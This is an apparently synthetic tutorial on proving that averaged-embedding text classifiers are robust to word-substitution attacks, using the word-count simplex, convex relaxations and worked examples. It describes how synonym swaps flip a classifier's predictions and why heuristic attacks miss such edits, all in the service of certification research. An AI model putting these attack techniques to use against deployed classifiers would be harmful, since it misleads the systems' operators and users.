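# Certifying bag-of-words text classifiers against word substitutions with simplex-constrained inputs

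## Averaged word embeddings, word substitution attacks and certificates

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many numerical parameters fitted to labelled examples. Even when a classifier is accurate on ordinary text, somebody can often change its prediction by swapping a few words for near-synonyms, although no human reader would change their mind. Certification is the attempt to prove, for a given text and a given list of permitted edits, that no combination of those edits changes the prediction.

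Such proofs are easiest to follow for the averaged-embedding classifier, one of the simplest neural classifiers, which represents a text by the average of its word vectors. It is also called a bag-of-words classifier because the average depends on which words a text contains and how often each appears, but not on their order.

### From words to class scores

The classifier stores an embedding, which is a vector of numbers, for every word in its vocabulary. Given a text of L words, it looks up their embeddings e₁, …, e_L and takes the mean, z = (e₁ + … + e_L)/L, counting a repeated word each time it occurs. From then on, it represents the text by z, which has the same length for every text.

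This vector then passes through a series of layers. Each layer applies an affine step, which multiplies the vector by a matrix W and adds a vector b. Every layer except the last then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(t) = max(0, t), to each resulting number t, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such functions make the network non-linear, as Albarghouthi (2021) explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*; a stack of affine steps alone would be equivalent to a single affine step. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

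Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, built a model of this kind to classify IMDB film reviews. It takes pretrained GloVe vectors, which have 300 numbers per word, and passes each one through a learned layer. It then averages the resulting vectors and feeds the mean to a two-layer network with 100 hidden units. The network outputs a single score, and the sign of that score determines which of the two classes the model predicts. Because the learned layer processes each word separately, one can compute its output once for the whole vocabulary, so the network's input is still an average of vectors looked up in a table.

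Robustness depends on the margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. There is one margin per rival, and the prediction stays correct as long as all of them are positive.

In a made-up example, the words of the text "a great film" have the vectors (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3), so their mean z is (1, 1). The hidden layer computes ReLU(2z₁ − z₂) and ReLU(z₂ − z₁), which gives 1 and 0. The positive score is the first hidden value and the negative score is the second plus 0.4, so the scores are 1 and 0.4 and the margin is 0.6. Replacing "great" with "decent", whose vector is (1.5, 0), moves the mean to (0.5, 1). The hidden values become 0 and 0.5, the scores become 0 and 0.9, and the margin drops to −0.9. The prediction flips from positive to negative even though the mean moves by only a third of the difference between the two word vectors.

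### Word substitution attacks

The same thing happens to real networks. In an example from Jia and colleagues, a convolutional network (one that scans short windows of words) labels a review containing the phrase "made one of the best films" as positive. Replacing "made" with "delivered", "best" with "better" and "films" with "movies" turns the label negative, although the new phrase is still praise, if arguably fainter. Sometimes one harmless swap is enough. A normally trained network correctly labelled a review negative when its author had "finally found a movie worse than" some other film, but labelled it positive when "found" was changed to "discovered".

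The rule for which edits an attack may make defines the perturbation set, which contains all the texts that the adversary may produce from the original. Jia and colleagues allow each word up to eight substitutes, chosen from its nearest neighbours in a vector space built to keep antonyms far apart, and use a language model to exclude replacements that make the text too implausible. Every word may change at once. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) instead allows at most δ changes and takes its synonyms from a paraphrase database. Definitions have changed little since. *S-GBT* (2026) also lets each word stay the same or be replaced by a listed synonym, and requires the same label for every combination.

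These sets are enormous because the numbers of choices for each word multiply. For the IMDB reviews, Jia and colleagues count a median of 10³¹ permitted variants per review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

Giving all neighbouring words the same vector would prevent swaps between them from changing the classifier's output, but it would also merge words with opposite meanings. Neighbours have neighbours of their own, so all words connected through a chain of neighbours would have to share a vector. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 of 50,000 words would end up with the same one, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", which a sentiment classifier needs to tell apart.

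### Why a failed attack proves nothing

If a search program tries many substitutions on a review and the prediction never changes, the classifier may be robust on that review, or the search may have been poor. The genetic algorithm that Jia and colleagues ran keeps 60 candidate texts at a time and mutates and recombines them for 40 rounds. That is a respectable effort, but it covers almost none of a set of 10³¹ possible texts.

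Huang and colleagues measured how much a search can miss by comparing HotFlip, a standard heuristic attack, with an exhaustive check of every permitted variant. They used sentences from film reviews that were short enough to make this check feasible. In one sentence, which praised a film as the kind of romp "that hollywood too rarely provides", replacing "provides" with "gives" flipped the prediction from positive to negative, but HotFlip had not found the swap. A network trained to withstand HotFlip kept 74.9% accuracy against it when the attack could introduce up to three typos per sentence, but only 25.8% when all possible sets of three typos were checked. For synonym swaps the two figures were close, at 76.8% and 74.6%, but there were at most 5,136 variants per sentence, compared with 1,436,026 for typos. The search therefore seems to miss more when more variants are permitted, and a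 full-length review has far more variants than any of these sentences, too many to check exhaustively.

A certificate is a proof that all margins stay positive over the whole perturbation set. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, state the task as a minimisation. Write f_y(x′) for the score that class y receives on an edited text x′. For the correct class y and each rival r, find

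m = min over all permitted x′ of ( f_y(x′) − f_r(x′) ).

If m is positive for every rival, the prediction cannot change. An attack computes the margin at particular edited texts, so the smallest value it finds is an upper bound on m, and a single negative value shows that the prediction can change. A certifier computes a lower bound on m, and if this bound is positive for every rival, the classifier is robust on that text. When the attack finds only positive margins and the lower bound is negative, it remains unknown whether the prediction can change.

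Over a whole test set this gives two measurable quantities with the interesting one in between. True robust accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted edit. Attack accuracy, the share that it still labels correctly after a search for harmful edits, can only be equal or higher. Certified accuracy, the share with both a correct label and a certificate, can only be equal or lower:

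certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy.

For an averaged-embedding classifier that Jia and colleagues trained with certification in mind, the proven lower bound on robust accuracy was 68.9% and the upper bound from an attack was 70.5%, a range of only 1.6 percentage points. For the same architecture trained on randomly perturbed reviews, the bounds were 3.5% and 34.6%. This wider gap could come from a crude proof technique or a weak attack, and we can't determine which from the two bounds alone.

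### Convex sets and relaxations

No one can check 10³¹ texts one by one. Instead, we can enclose the points that represent them in a solid shape and use a little geometry to reason about the shape.

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A disc is convex, but a crescent is not. A vertex is a corner of the set, meaning a point that does not lie between two other points of the set. The convex hull of some points is the smallest convex set that contains them all. For nails in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. It is also the set of all weighted averages of the points, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. A linear function on the hull of finitely many points takes its smallest value at a vertex, so we can find that value by checking the finitely many vertices, even when the hull contains infinitely many points.

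A relaxation replaces the true set with a larger one that is easier to minimize over. The minimum over the larger set is at most the minimum over the true set, so if the margin is positive everywhere in the relaxation, it is positive for every real text. The converse does not hold, because a negative margin may occur at a point that no text and no run of the network could produce.

Relaxation is also useful inside the network, because the ReLU makes the minimisation hard. Suppose that a neuron's input t lies between −1 and 1. The graph of the ReLU is then a bent line from (−1, 0) through (0, 0) to (1, 1), which is not convex. Its convex hull is the triangle with those three corners. At t = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle also admits every value up to 0.5, and this gap is called slack. Slack accumulates from layer to layer, so a bound can be valid but far too pessimistic to certify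 anything. A relaxation with little slack is called tight, and much of the research on certification is a search for tighter relaxations that are still fast to compute.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is complete if it refuses to certify only when a harmful edit exists within the set under examination. To achieve this, it treats the ReLUs exactly. Each ReLU is either on (it passes its input) or off (it outputs zero), and once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is an affine function whose minimum over a convex region with finitely many corners is easy to find. But a hundred ReLUs have 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, roughly 10³⁰. Good verifiers prune most of them by splitting the problem on one neuron, bounding the margin in each half with a relaxation, and dropping any half where the bound is already positive. All known methods still take exponential time in the worst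 case, and Li and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete.

An incomplete verifier skips the case analysis and computes only a lower bound from a relaxation. This is fast, but it may fail to certify a robust input. Li and colleagues regard this trade-off between scalability and tightness as the main obstacle in the field. Other methods can handle larger models, but their certificates have a small, controlled probability of being wrong. *CluCERT* (2025) applies one of these methods, based on random word replacements, to large language models.

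Complete verification has improved a lot but still runs out of time on hard cases. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a trial of α,β-CROWN, the competition's winning tool, on image classifiers trained to be certifiable. With 1,000 seconds per task, it failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 tasks, about 5%. On the worst network, it failed to finish 14.33%. They still call neural network verification an open problem.

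The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, has much smaller networks, with one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. A separate language model turns each sentence into a vector, and the verifier must show that the network assigns the same class to every point in a box around the vectors of some machine-generated variants. The difficulty is that other paraphrases may fall outside the box, where the proof does not cover them.

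### Where the subject came from, and why averaging helps

Provable defences for text classifiers predate current neural networks. Jia and colleagues cite Globerson and Roweis, who in 2006 trained linear classifiers to withstand the deletion of features. Work on provable defences for neural text classifiers began in 2019 with two concurrent papers, one by Jia and colleagues and one by Huang and colleagues. Both adapted interval bound propagation from image classification to discrete changes of words or characters. This method passes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value forward through the network.

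In *Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2021) then turned to averaged embeddings. They write the mean vector as Ex, where the columns of the matrix E are the word vectors and x gives each word's share of the text. The possible x lie in a simplex, which generalizes the triangle to any number of dimensions. Huang and colleagues had also used a simplex, but they built it around one sentence using its single-word edits. In the later paper, the adversary may replace the entire text.

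An averaging classifier ignores word order, so it cannot tell "good, not bad" from "bad, not good". Simple models like this can still be useful. For example, Jia and colleagues used a closely related model, which adds up word vectors, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it reached 83% accuracy. Small verified networks could also screen inputs before they reach a larger model, as safeNLP's designers suggest.

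A better reason to use averaged embeddings is that averaging is linear. In a network with attention or recurrence, words interact through products and other non-linear operations before the network summarizes the text, and a certifier has to relax those operations too. With averaging, if the adversary may write any text at all, the possible means fill the convex hull of the word vectors, except for some points that a long enough text can approximate arbitrarily closely. The certifier therefore starts with an exact description of the possible inputs, and only relaxing the ReLUs introduces slack.

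## A text as a point in the simplex of word counts

Averaging discards word order, so an averaged-embedding classifier uses only a text's word frequencies. The words of the vocabulary are numbered from 1 to v. If word w occurs n_w times in a text of L words, its share of the text is x_w = n_w/L. The word-count vector x = (x₁, …, x_v) lists these shares for the whole vocabulary, with zeros for words not in the text. Its entries are nonnegative and sum to 1. The count simplex is the set of all vectors with these two properties.

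Now place the word vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix E, which has d rows if each word vector has d numbers, and v columns. Writing e_w for the vector of vocabulary word w, we get

Ex = x₁e₁ + … + x_v e_v = (n₁e₁ + … + n_v e_v)/L.

The bracket contains each word's vector as many times as the word occurs, so Ex is the mean embedding z. This notation is from Singh and colleagues, but the classifier is older. Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues (2015) called it a deep averaging network in *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification*. In their example, "Predator is a masterpiece", each word has weight 1/4, so x has four entries of 1/4 and zeros elsewhere.

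The made-up classifier from the previous section has a vocabulary of four words, "a", "great", "film" and "decent". With the columns of E in that order, its first row is (0, 3, 0, 1.5) and its second is (0, 0, 3, 0). The text "a great film" has x = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0), and multiplying by E gives the mean (1, 1), as before. For "a great great film", x = (1/4, 1/2, 1/4, 0) and the mean is (1.5, 0.75), which raises the margin from 0.6 to 1.85. Writing "a great film" twice gives the same x as writing it once, so x contains no information about length either.

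The first layer computes W(Ex) + b, which equals (WE)x + b. We can therefore multiply W and E once, store the product, and treat x as the network's input. In the example, W has the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1), so WE has the rows (0, 6, −3, 3) and (0, −3, 3, −1.5). Applied to "a great film", these give 1 and 0, the same hidden values as before. The stored matrix is large but manageable, with 100 rows and 50,000 columns, or five million entries, for the film-review classifier of Jia and colleagues.

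### The geometry of the count simplex

With a four-word vocabulary, the count simplex is a tetrahedron. At each vertex, one entry of x is 1 and the others are 0, so the text is a single word repeated any number of times. Points on an edge are mixtures of two words, and every subset of the vocabulary has its own face. Word dropout, a training technique of Iyyer and colleagues, deletes each word of a training text with a probability of about 30% and averages the vectors of the remaining words. The shortened text's x always lies on the face whose vertices are the original text's words.

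All vertices are equally far apart, so distances between word-count vectors do not depend on what the words mean. Iyyer and colleagues consider the eleven-word sentence "I really loved Rosamund Pike's performance in the movie Gone Girl". Replacing "loved" with "liked" lowers one entry of x by 1/11 and raises another by 1/11. Replacing it with "despised" moves x just as far. The two edits differ in size only after multiplication by E. Even then, the mean embeddings of the three sentences are almost identical, although those for "loved" and "liked" are slightly closer to each other. The later layers have to magnify this small difference for the classifier to label the "despised" sentence correctly.

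Since Ex is a weighted average of the word vectors, E maps the count simplex onto their convex hull. A vertex of the simplex need not map to a corner of the hull. In the example, "decent" has the vector (1.5, 0), halfway between "a" and "great", so the tetrahedron maps onto a triangle, and the one-word text "decent" and the two-word text "a great" have the same mean and scores.

The practical reason for folding E into the first layer is that the count simplex can be described with only v inequalities, x_w ≥ 0, and one equation. Working with the hull directly is possible, but it is hard to describe by inequalities because it may have tens of thousands of corners in 300 dimensions.

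### A sum of one, or at most one

Singh and colleagues define their simplex a little differently, as the solid simplex, which is the set of non-negative vectors whose entries sum to at most 1. For a vocabulary of two words, the count simplex is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the solid simplex is the triangle between that segment and the origin.

The origin, its extra vertex, stands for the empty text. The mean of no vectors is undefined, so a program needs a convention for it. If the program uses the zero vector, the network predicts from its biases alone. At the other added points, the mean is that of a text in which some words have the zero vector. For example, if the entries of x sum to 0.7, 30% of the words have the zero vector.

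The solid simplex contains the count simplex, so a certificate over the solid simplex covers every real text. Whether the larger set makes certification harder depends on the word vectors. E maps the solid simplex to the convex hull of the word vectors and the origin. If the origin already lies in the hull of the word vectors, the two simplices have the same image and certification is no harder. This holds in the example, because "a" has the zero vector, and a linear program can check it for a real vocabulary. For the film-review classifier of Jia and colleagues, the origin probably lies outside the hull. The learned layer that the classifier applies to each word ends in a ReLU, which leaves no negative entries, and non-negative vectors average to zero only if they are all zero. Unless some word has exactly the zero vector, the image of the solid simplex therefore includes means that no text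 can produce.

The "at most" in the definition of a solid simplex is useful deeper in the network, because the outputs of a ReLU layer are non-negative but have no fixed sum. After rescaling, they fit into a solid simplex but not a count simplex.

### From points back to texts

A text of L words corresponds to a point in the count simplex whose entries are all multiples of 1/L. With the four-word vocabulary, there are 64 three-word texts but only 20 such points, since reordering a text leaves x unchanged. The simplex also contains infinitely many points that no three-word text produces. A verifier that searches the whole simplex includes these points, so it might reject a classifier because of one of them.

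If the adversary may write texts of any length, the texts are dense in the count simplex, meaning that they come arbitrarily close to every point of it. For any point x and length L, we can construct a nearby text by giving each word w as many copies as Lx_w, rounded down. This leaves fewer than v places free, where v is the vocabulary size, and these go one each to the words that lost most in the rounding. Each word's share of the text is then less than 1/L away from its target x_w, so the error goes to zero as L grows.

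The margin is also a continuous function of x, because affine steps and ReLUs are continuous. Suppose the margin is −0.01 at some point x*. It then stays negative at all points within some small distance of x*, and some sufficiently long text falls within that distance. A negative margin anywhere in the count simplex therefore implies that a finite text breaks the prediction. If the adversary can use unlimited text, replacing the discrete set of texts with a continuous set does not change whether a negative margin exists.

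The argument leaves open the case where the smallest margin over the simplex is exactly zero. If a ReLU network's parameters are rational, as all numbers stored in a computer are, some text attains this minimum, so the margins cannot all be positive and only approach zero as texts get longer. The ReLUs divide the simplex into regions on which the margin is affine, so the minimum occurs at a corner of one of these regions. The corner solves a system of linear equations with rational coefficients, so its coordinates are also rational. Written with a common denominator L, they are the word shares of a text with L words. This text may be extremely long and will rarely be grammatical.

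When the text length is fixed, certification over the simplex can fail even if no text of that length changes the prediction. Let s be the share of the word "great", and suppose that the margin is |s − 0.5| − 0.08, which two ReLUs can compute. In a five-word text, s is a multiple of 0.2, so it differs from 0.5 by at least 0.1 and the margin is at least 0.02. The prediction is therefore the same for every five-word text. Over the simplex, however, the margin falls to −0.08 at s = 0.5, so no valid method that works on the simplex can certify the classifier. A seven-word text can change the prediction, because three copies of "great" give s ≈ 0.43 and a margin of about −0.009.

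The loss shrinks as texts get longer, and it has a bound that doesn't depend on vocabulary size or the number of dimensions. If L words are drawn independently at random, each with the probability that x assigns to it, the mean of their vectors has expected value Ex. Its expected squared distance from Ex is at most R²/L, where R is the length of the longest word vector. At least one possible sample must have a squared distance no greater than the expected value, so some text of exactly L words has a mean within R/√L of Ex. For a 200-word review, this is about 7% of R. How much that distance matters depends on how steeply the margin changes with the mean.

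### Same words, different order

The questions "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" contain the same six words, once each. They therefore have the same x, and every averaged-embedding classifier assigns them the same scores, whatever its parameters. The pair comes from *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), a large collection of sentence pairs that have almost the same words but often different meanings. The task is to say whether the two sentences are paraphrases. A bag-of-words model trained on ordinary question pairs reached 83.2% accuracy on such pairs but only 29.0% on the PAWS pairs. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training data raised the latter figure to 30.0%. The same addition raised the accuracy of BERT, a transformer network that uses word order, from 33.5% to 85.0%. About 31% of the PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so the bag-of-words model did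 roughly as well as a program that always answers "paraphrase".

Jia and colleagues give an even simpler task, deciding whether the first and last words of a text are the same. The texts "film great film" and "film film great" need different answers, but in both, "film" has a share of 2/3 and "great" has a share of 1/3. A recurrent network, which processes the words in order, learned the task and was certified on all 1,000 test examples.

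Word order hardly matters for many classification tasks. In *Baseline Needs More Love*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2018) shuffled the words of every training text, trained a recurrent network on the result and tested it on normal texts. On a task of assigning questions to topics, accuracy was 72.89% with shuffling and 72.78% without. On restaurant and business reviews, shuffling lowered accuracy from 95.11% to 93.49%. Order matters more for sentiment, as in their example of "not really good" and "really not good". A guarantee may be worth less when the classifier ignores such differences, but it also covers more, because a certificate for x applies to every reordering of the text.

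One possible repair is to count pairs of adjacent words instead of single words. The mean still has the form Ex, with one column of E per pair, but real texts no longer come close to every point in the simplex. For example, no text, however long, can consist half of the pair "not good" and half of the pair "very bad", because the pair after "not good" must begin with "good". A certificate over the simplex of pairs is still valid, but the density argument fails, and the verifier may reject a classifier because of pair frequencies that no text comes close to.

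### Sums, maxima and vectors that depend on context

Some classifiers add up the word vectors without dividing by L. The sum is L·Ex, so if all texts have the same length, the only change is that LE replaces E. If lengths vary up to a maximum M, we can divide the raw word counts by M. The entries then sum to at most 1, so the solid simplex is the natural set, and the empty text is one of its vertices. Without a maximum length, the sums are unbounded and no simplex contains them. Averaging avoids this, and Iyyer and colleagues also found in preliminary experiments that it gave better results than summing.

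Whether word vectors are summed or averaged matters for the model that Singh and colleagues verified, which classifies dishes from a photograph and a recipe. They took its design from *Supervised Multimodal Bitransformers for Classifying Images and Text* (Kiela, Bhooshan and colleagues, 2019), which sums the recipe's word vectors, but they describe taking the mean. Both versions append the resulting 300 numbers to 2,048 numbers that an image network computes from the photograph.

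The representation still works with this second input, the photograph, as long as the adversary cannot change it. The first layer's matrix can be split into W_t for the text and W_p for the photograph, whose vector is p. The layer then computes (W_tE)x + (W_p p + b), where W_p p + b is constant and acts as a new bias. Fixing the photograph also makes it reasonable to let the adversary write any text. If a classifier takes only text, such an adversary can write a text of another class, so a certificate over the whole simplex would require the same prediction for every text.

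Max pooling, which Shen and colleagues compare with averaging, takes the largest value in each dimension over all the words of the text, so the result depends on which words occur, not how often. With the example vectors, a text of 1,000 copies of "a" gives (0, 0), and changing one copy to "film" gives (0, 3), although x barely changes. Max pooling is therefore discontinuous in x, and the continuity argument does not apply. The same is true of a hybrid that Shen and colleagues propose, which averages over short windows of adjacent words and then takes the maximum over windows. The hybrid retains some word order and improves accuracy on the reviews from 93.59% to 95.81%, but its output is not linear in x.

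The representation fits only if the network averages over words before it combines information from different words in any other way. The learned layer of Jia and colleagues meets this condition despite its ReLU, and only changes the columns of E. Their convolutional and recurrent classifiers do not, because they average hidden states that already depend on neighbouring words. Huang and colleagues use a different kind of simplex for a convolutional network. They concatenate the word vectors of a sentence, which preserves word order, and each vertex represents a whole sentence rather than one word repeated.

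BERT fails for the same reason as the recurrent classifier. Its input for each position is the sum of a word vector, a position vector and a segment vector, which marks which part of the input the word belongs to. Averaging these inputs directly would still work, since for a single text of fixed length the position and segment vectors only add a constant to Ex. But BERT passes them through many layers that combine information from all positions, and the text classifier of Kiela and colleagues uses the first output vector of the last layer. By then the vector for "bad" depends on the whole sentence, so no fixed column of E could represent the word.

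### Unknown words

A text may contain words outside the vocabulary, such as rare names or misspellings. Jia and colleagues delete them from the film reviews before averaging, so L counts only the remaining words and x stays in the count simplex. They did this because their adversary could not replace these words, so a classifier that relied on them could have achieved high certified accuracy without being robust in any useful sense.

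Alternatively, a program can include unknown words in L and give them the zero vector. The entries of x for the known words then sum to less than 1, which again leads to the solid simplex. It can also give all unknown words one shared vector, which adds a column to E and a vertex to the simplex. Shen and colleagues instead give each word without a pretrained vector its own column, which starts with random values between −0.01 and 0.01 and is adjusted in training.

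If the classifier deletes unknown words or maps them all to a shared vector, a certificate also covers strings that nobody has seen before, because the classifier treats them all alike. Misspelling "great" as "graet" then has the same effect as deleting the word or replacing it with the shared unknown word.

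## Which edits the simplex describes, and the worst case for a linear score

An adversary who edits a text moves its word-count vector x, and how far x can move depends on which edits the rules permit. The adversary might be free to write any text at all, to add a few words, to swap a few words for synonyms, or to swap every word. Each rule gives a different set of reachable x, and these sets are easiest to compare on a classifier without hidden layers. Its margin is a linear function of the mean embedding Ex, so it is also a weighted sum of the word shares:

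s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_v x_v.

The weight w_j is the margin of a text that contains only word j. Most linear classifiers also add a constant b. Since the entries of x sum to 1, adding b to every weight has the same effect, so we can leave the constant out.

The margin of a text of L words is the total of its words' weights divided by L, with a repeated word counted each time it appears. The total has the same sign as the margin and is easier to work with by hand. For example, a ten-word positive review might contain "great" with weight 2.0, "moving" with weight 1.5, "fine" with weight 0.5, and seven words with weight 0. The total is 4.0 and the margin is 0.4, so the classifier labels the review correctly.

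A linear score reaches its minimum over a convex set at a vertex, so for each adversary we need to know where the vertices are and whether the adversary could write the texts they represent.

### Any text at all

The strongest adversary discards the text and writes a new one of any length. The vertices of the count simplex are one-word texts, which this adversary can write, so the hull of the reachable points is the whole simplex. The lowest possible score is the smallest weight in the vocabulary:

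min s(x) = min over all words j of w_j.

If the worst word is "awful", with weight −2.5, the example's margin can fall from 0.4 to a minimum of −2.5, which it reaches when the text is just "awful".

Singh and colleagues likewise take the smallest and largest weights, each plus the constant, as the limits of a linear function over their simplex. This is right for the count simplex, but theirs is the solid simplex, which also has a vertex at the origin, where the function equals the constant. If all weights are positive, the constant is the true minimum, and their lower limit is too high. A program that uses the solid simplex should therefore treat the empty text as one more word, with weight zero.

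No useful text-only classifier, including a deep network, can have a certificate over the whole simplex, because the certificate would cover every text and require them all to have the same class. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, certified accuracy against this adversary cannot exceed 50%, and only a constant classifier can reach 50%.

The same problem arises with images. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, study attackers who may change a few pixels anywhere in an image. The smallest box containing all the images such an attacker can produce is the entire input space, and they point out that a network can't be robust over that whole space because it doesn't give all inputs the same class.

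Singh and colleagues avoid this problem because their dish classifier also receives a photograph, which the adversary can't change. They imagine a website whose operators choose the photographs carefully but let the public write the recipes. In a linear version of such a classifier, the photograph p adds c(p) to the margin, which becomes s(x) + c(p). The prediction stays the same for every possible text exactly when c(p) is greater than 2.5, which is enough to outweigh a recipe consisting only of the word "awful". With several classes, each rival class has its own weights and its own worst word. This worst word is the same for every photograph because the contributions of the text and the photograph are added. With hidden layers, a word's effect can depend on the photograph, so the worst word can too.

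The protected input must also be enough to determine the right answer. In the inference task of Jia and colleagues, the classifier judges whether a second sentence follows from the first, and the adversary may change only the second. The first sentence is as safe from tampering as the photograph, but a certificate against arbitrary second sentences would still be undesirable, because the right answer depends on the second sentence and a classifier that ignored it would be useless.

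### Added words

A text-only classifier can still have meaningful certificates if part of the text stays in place. Suppose that the adversary must keep all L original words, with word-count vector x₀, but may add up to k words of its own. If it adds all k, they make up a share ρ = k/(L + k) of the new text, and

x = (1 − ρ)x₀ + ρy,

where y is the word-count vector of the added words. Let u_j be the vertex of the count simplex that belongs to word j, with a 1 in entry j and zeros elsewhere. Adding k copies of word j leads to the point (1 − ρ)x₀ + ρu_j. With fewer copies, x lies on the line between x₀ and this point. The hull of everything reachable is therefore the hull of x₀ and the points (1 − ρ)x₀ + ρu_j.

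This set is a copy of the count simplex, shrunk towards x₀ by the factor ρ. If the adversary may add any word in the vocabulary, x₀ already lies in the hull of the other points, because x₀ is itself a weighted average of the u_j. If the adversary must choose from a list that lacks some word of the text, x₀ becomes an additional vertex. The set is a simplex in both cases, and every vertex is a real text, so the linear minimum is exact. With the whole vocabulary available, it is

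min s(x) = (1 − ρ)s(x₀) + ρ · min over all words j of w_j.

In the example, each added "awful" lowers the total by 2.5, and no other added word lowers it more. Adding one leaves a total of 1.5, so the review is provably robust to one addition, with a margin of 1.5/11, or about 0.14. Adding two brings the total to −1.0 and flips the prediction, so the review is provably not robust to two.

The number of additions needs a limit because, as k grows, ρ approaches 1 and the shrunken simplex expands to nearly fill the original one. The adversary can then take any text that the classifier clearly assigns to another class and append enough copies to outweigh the original words. This works against every non-constant averaged-embedding classifier, however many layers it has.

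Huang and colleagues suggest that verification for word substitutions could extend to attacks that add a prefix or suffix. When a classifier averages its word vectors, an added word has the same effect wherever it appears, so one calculation covers all these attacks. A convolutional network would need a separate analysis for each position.

*CERT-ED* (2024) considers a wider set of edits, in which the adversary may delete, insert or substitute words. It measures the budget by edit distance, the smallest number of such operations that turns one text into the other. In the example, deleting "great" and "moving" leaves a total of 0.5, and deleting "fine" as well leaves 0, which is no longer a positive margin. Substitution without a list of permitted words is far more harmful. Replacing "great" with "awful" removes 2.0 and adds −2.5, so a single edit lowers the total to −0.5. *CluCERT* defines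 a guarantee that covers every sentence differing from the original in at most d positions. Under that definition, our review would have no certificate even for d = 1, and arguably should not, since the edit changes the reviewer's stated opinion of the film.

### A limited number of substitutions

Most work on certification avoids this problem by giving each word a list of permitted substitutes, as in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT*. *SAFER* (2020) also assumes the lists are symmetric, so if "decent" may replace "great", "great" may replace "decent".

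A budget δ may limit how many words change. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) defines robustness both to all combinations of listed substitutes and to at most r substitutions at once. When a classifier is not robust to all combinations, the quantity of interest is the largest r for which it is robust.

Replacing one occurrence of word i with word j moves the word-count vector by (u_j − u_i)/L. Let M be the number of permitted single swaps in a text, and let p⁽¹⁾, …, p⁽ᴹ⁾ be the resulting word-count vectors. If δ = 1, the hull of x₀ and these M points is exact. The number of possible texts grows quickly with the budget δ. For the film-review sentences of Huang and colleagues, allowing up to one typo gave a maximum of 206 texts per sentence, counting the original, and allowing up to two typos gave a maximum of 21,116.

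Huang and colleagues considered it infeasible to work with the hull of so many points, and proposed a larger set with fewer vertices. They keep x₀ and stretch every single edit by the factor δ. The result is the dilated simplex, the convex hull of

x₀ and x₀ + δ(p⁽ᵐ⁾ − x₀), for m = 1, …, M.

For the sentence with 205 possible typos, the simplex has 206 vertices whatever the budget. Huang and colleagues define these vertices in the space of concatenated word vectors, but the formula also works for word-count vectors.

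To check that the dilated simplex contains every permitted text, consider a text x′ that differs from the original by t swaps at different positions, with t ≤ δ. Each swap moves x by a fixed amount, whatever the others do, so we can add up their effects:

x′ = x₀ + Σ (p⁽ᵐ⁾ − x₀) = (1 − t/δ)x₀ + Σ (1/δ)[x₀ + δ(p⁽ᵐ⁾ − x₀)],

where both sums run over the t swaps. The right-hand side is a weighted average of vertices of the dilated simplex. One weight is 1 − t/δ and the other t weights are 1/δ, so none is negative and they sum to 1. Hence x′ lies in the set. The proof requires the effects of separate swaps to add up, which is true of averaged or concatenated word vectors. It would fail for contextual embeddings, where one swap also changes the vectors of other words, and Huang and colleagues exclude these.

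A verifier designed for simplex inputs can use the set directly. We write

x = x₀ + δ · Σ λ_m (p⁽ᵐ⁾ − x₀),

where the λ_m are non-negative and sum to at most 1, and treat λ as the network's input. The formula is affine in λ, so we can fold it into the first layer, just as we folded in the embedding matrix E. The vector λ ranges over a solid simplex, whose origin now stands for the unedited text. Singh and colleagues use a similar substitution to turn another set, the points whose coordinates differ from a given input by at most ε in total, into a simplex.

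A linear score attains its minimum over the dilated simplex at a vertex, so the minimum is the original score minus δ times the largest drop that any single swap can cause (zero if no swap lowers the score). Suppose the permitted synonyms in the example can lower the score by at most 1.0 for "great", 1.8 for "moving" and 0.4 for "fine", and no swap of the other seven words lowers it. With δ = 3, the worst text contains all three harmful swaps and scores 4.0 − 1.0 − 1.8 − 0.4 = 0.8, which is still positive, so the review is robust. But the minimum over the dilated simplex is 4.0 − 3 × 1.8 = −1.4, so a verifier that uses this set can't certify the review.

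The vertex that gives this minimum does not correspond to any text, because "moving" occurs minus two times there. The worst substitute for "moving", which has weight −0.3, occurs three times, so the total is 2.0 + 0.5 − 2 × 1.5 − 3 × 0.3 = −1.4. The vertex also lies outside the count simplex, since its entry for "moving" is −0.2.

| Budget δ | True worst total | Minimum over the dilated simplex |
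|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −1.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −3.2 |

For δ = 2, the dilated simplex gives a loose bound that still certifies the text. Beyond δ = 3, the true minimum stays at 0.8 because no harmful swaps remain, while the dilated simplex's bound falls by 1.8 each time δ increases by 1. The two would agree up to a larger δ if several words had equally harmful substitutes. The worst case for the dilated simplex is a text with one very influential word and many unimportant ones.

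### The exact hull of few-word changes

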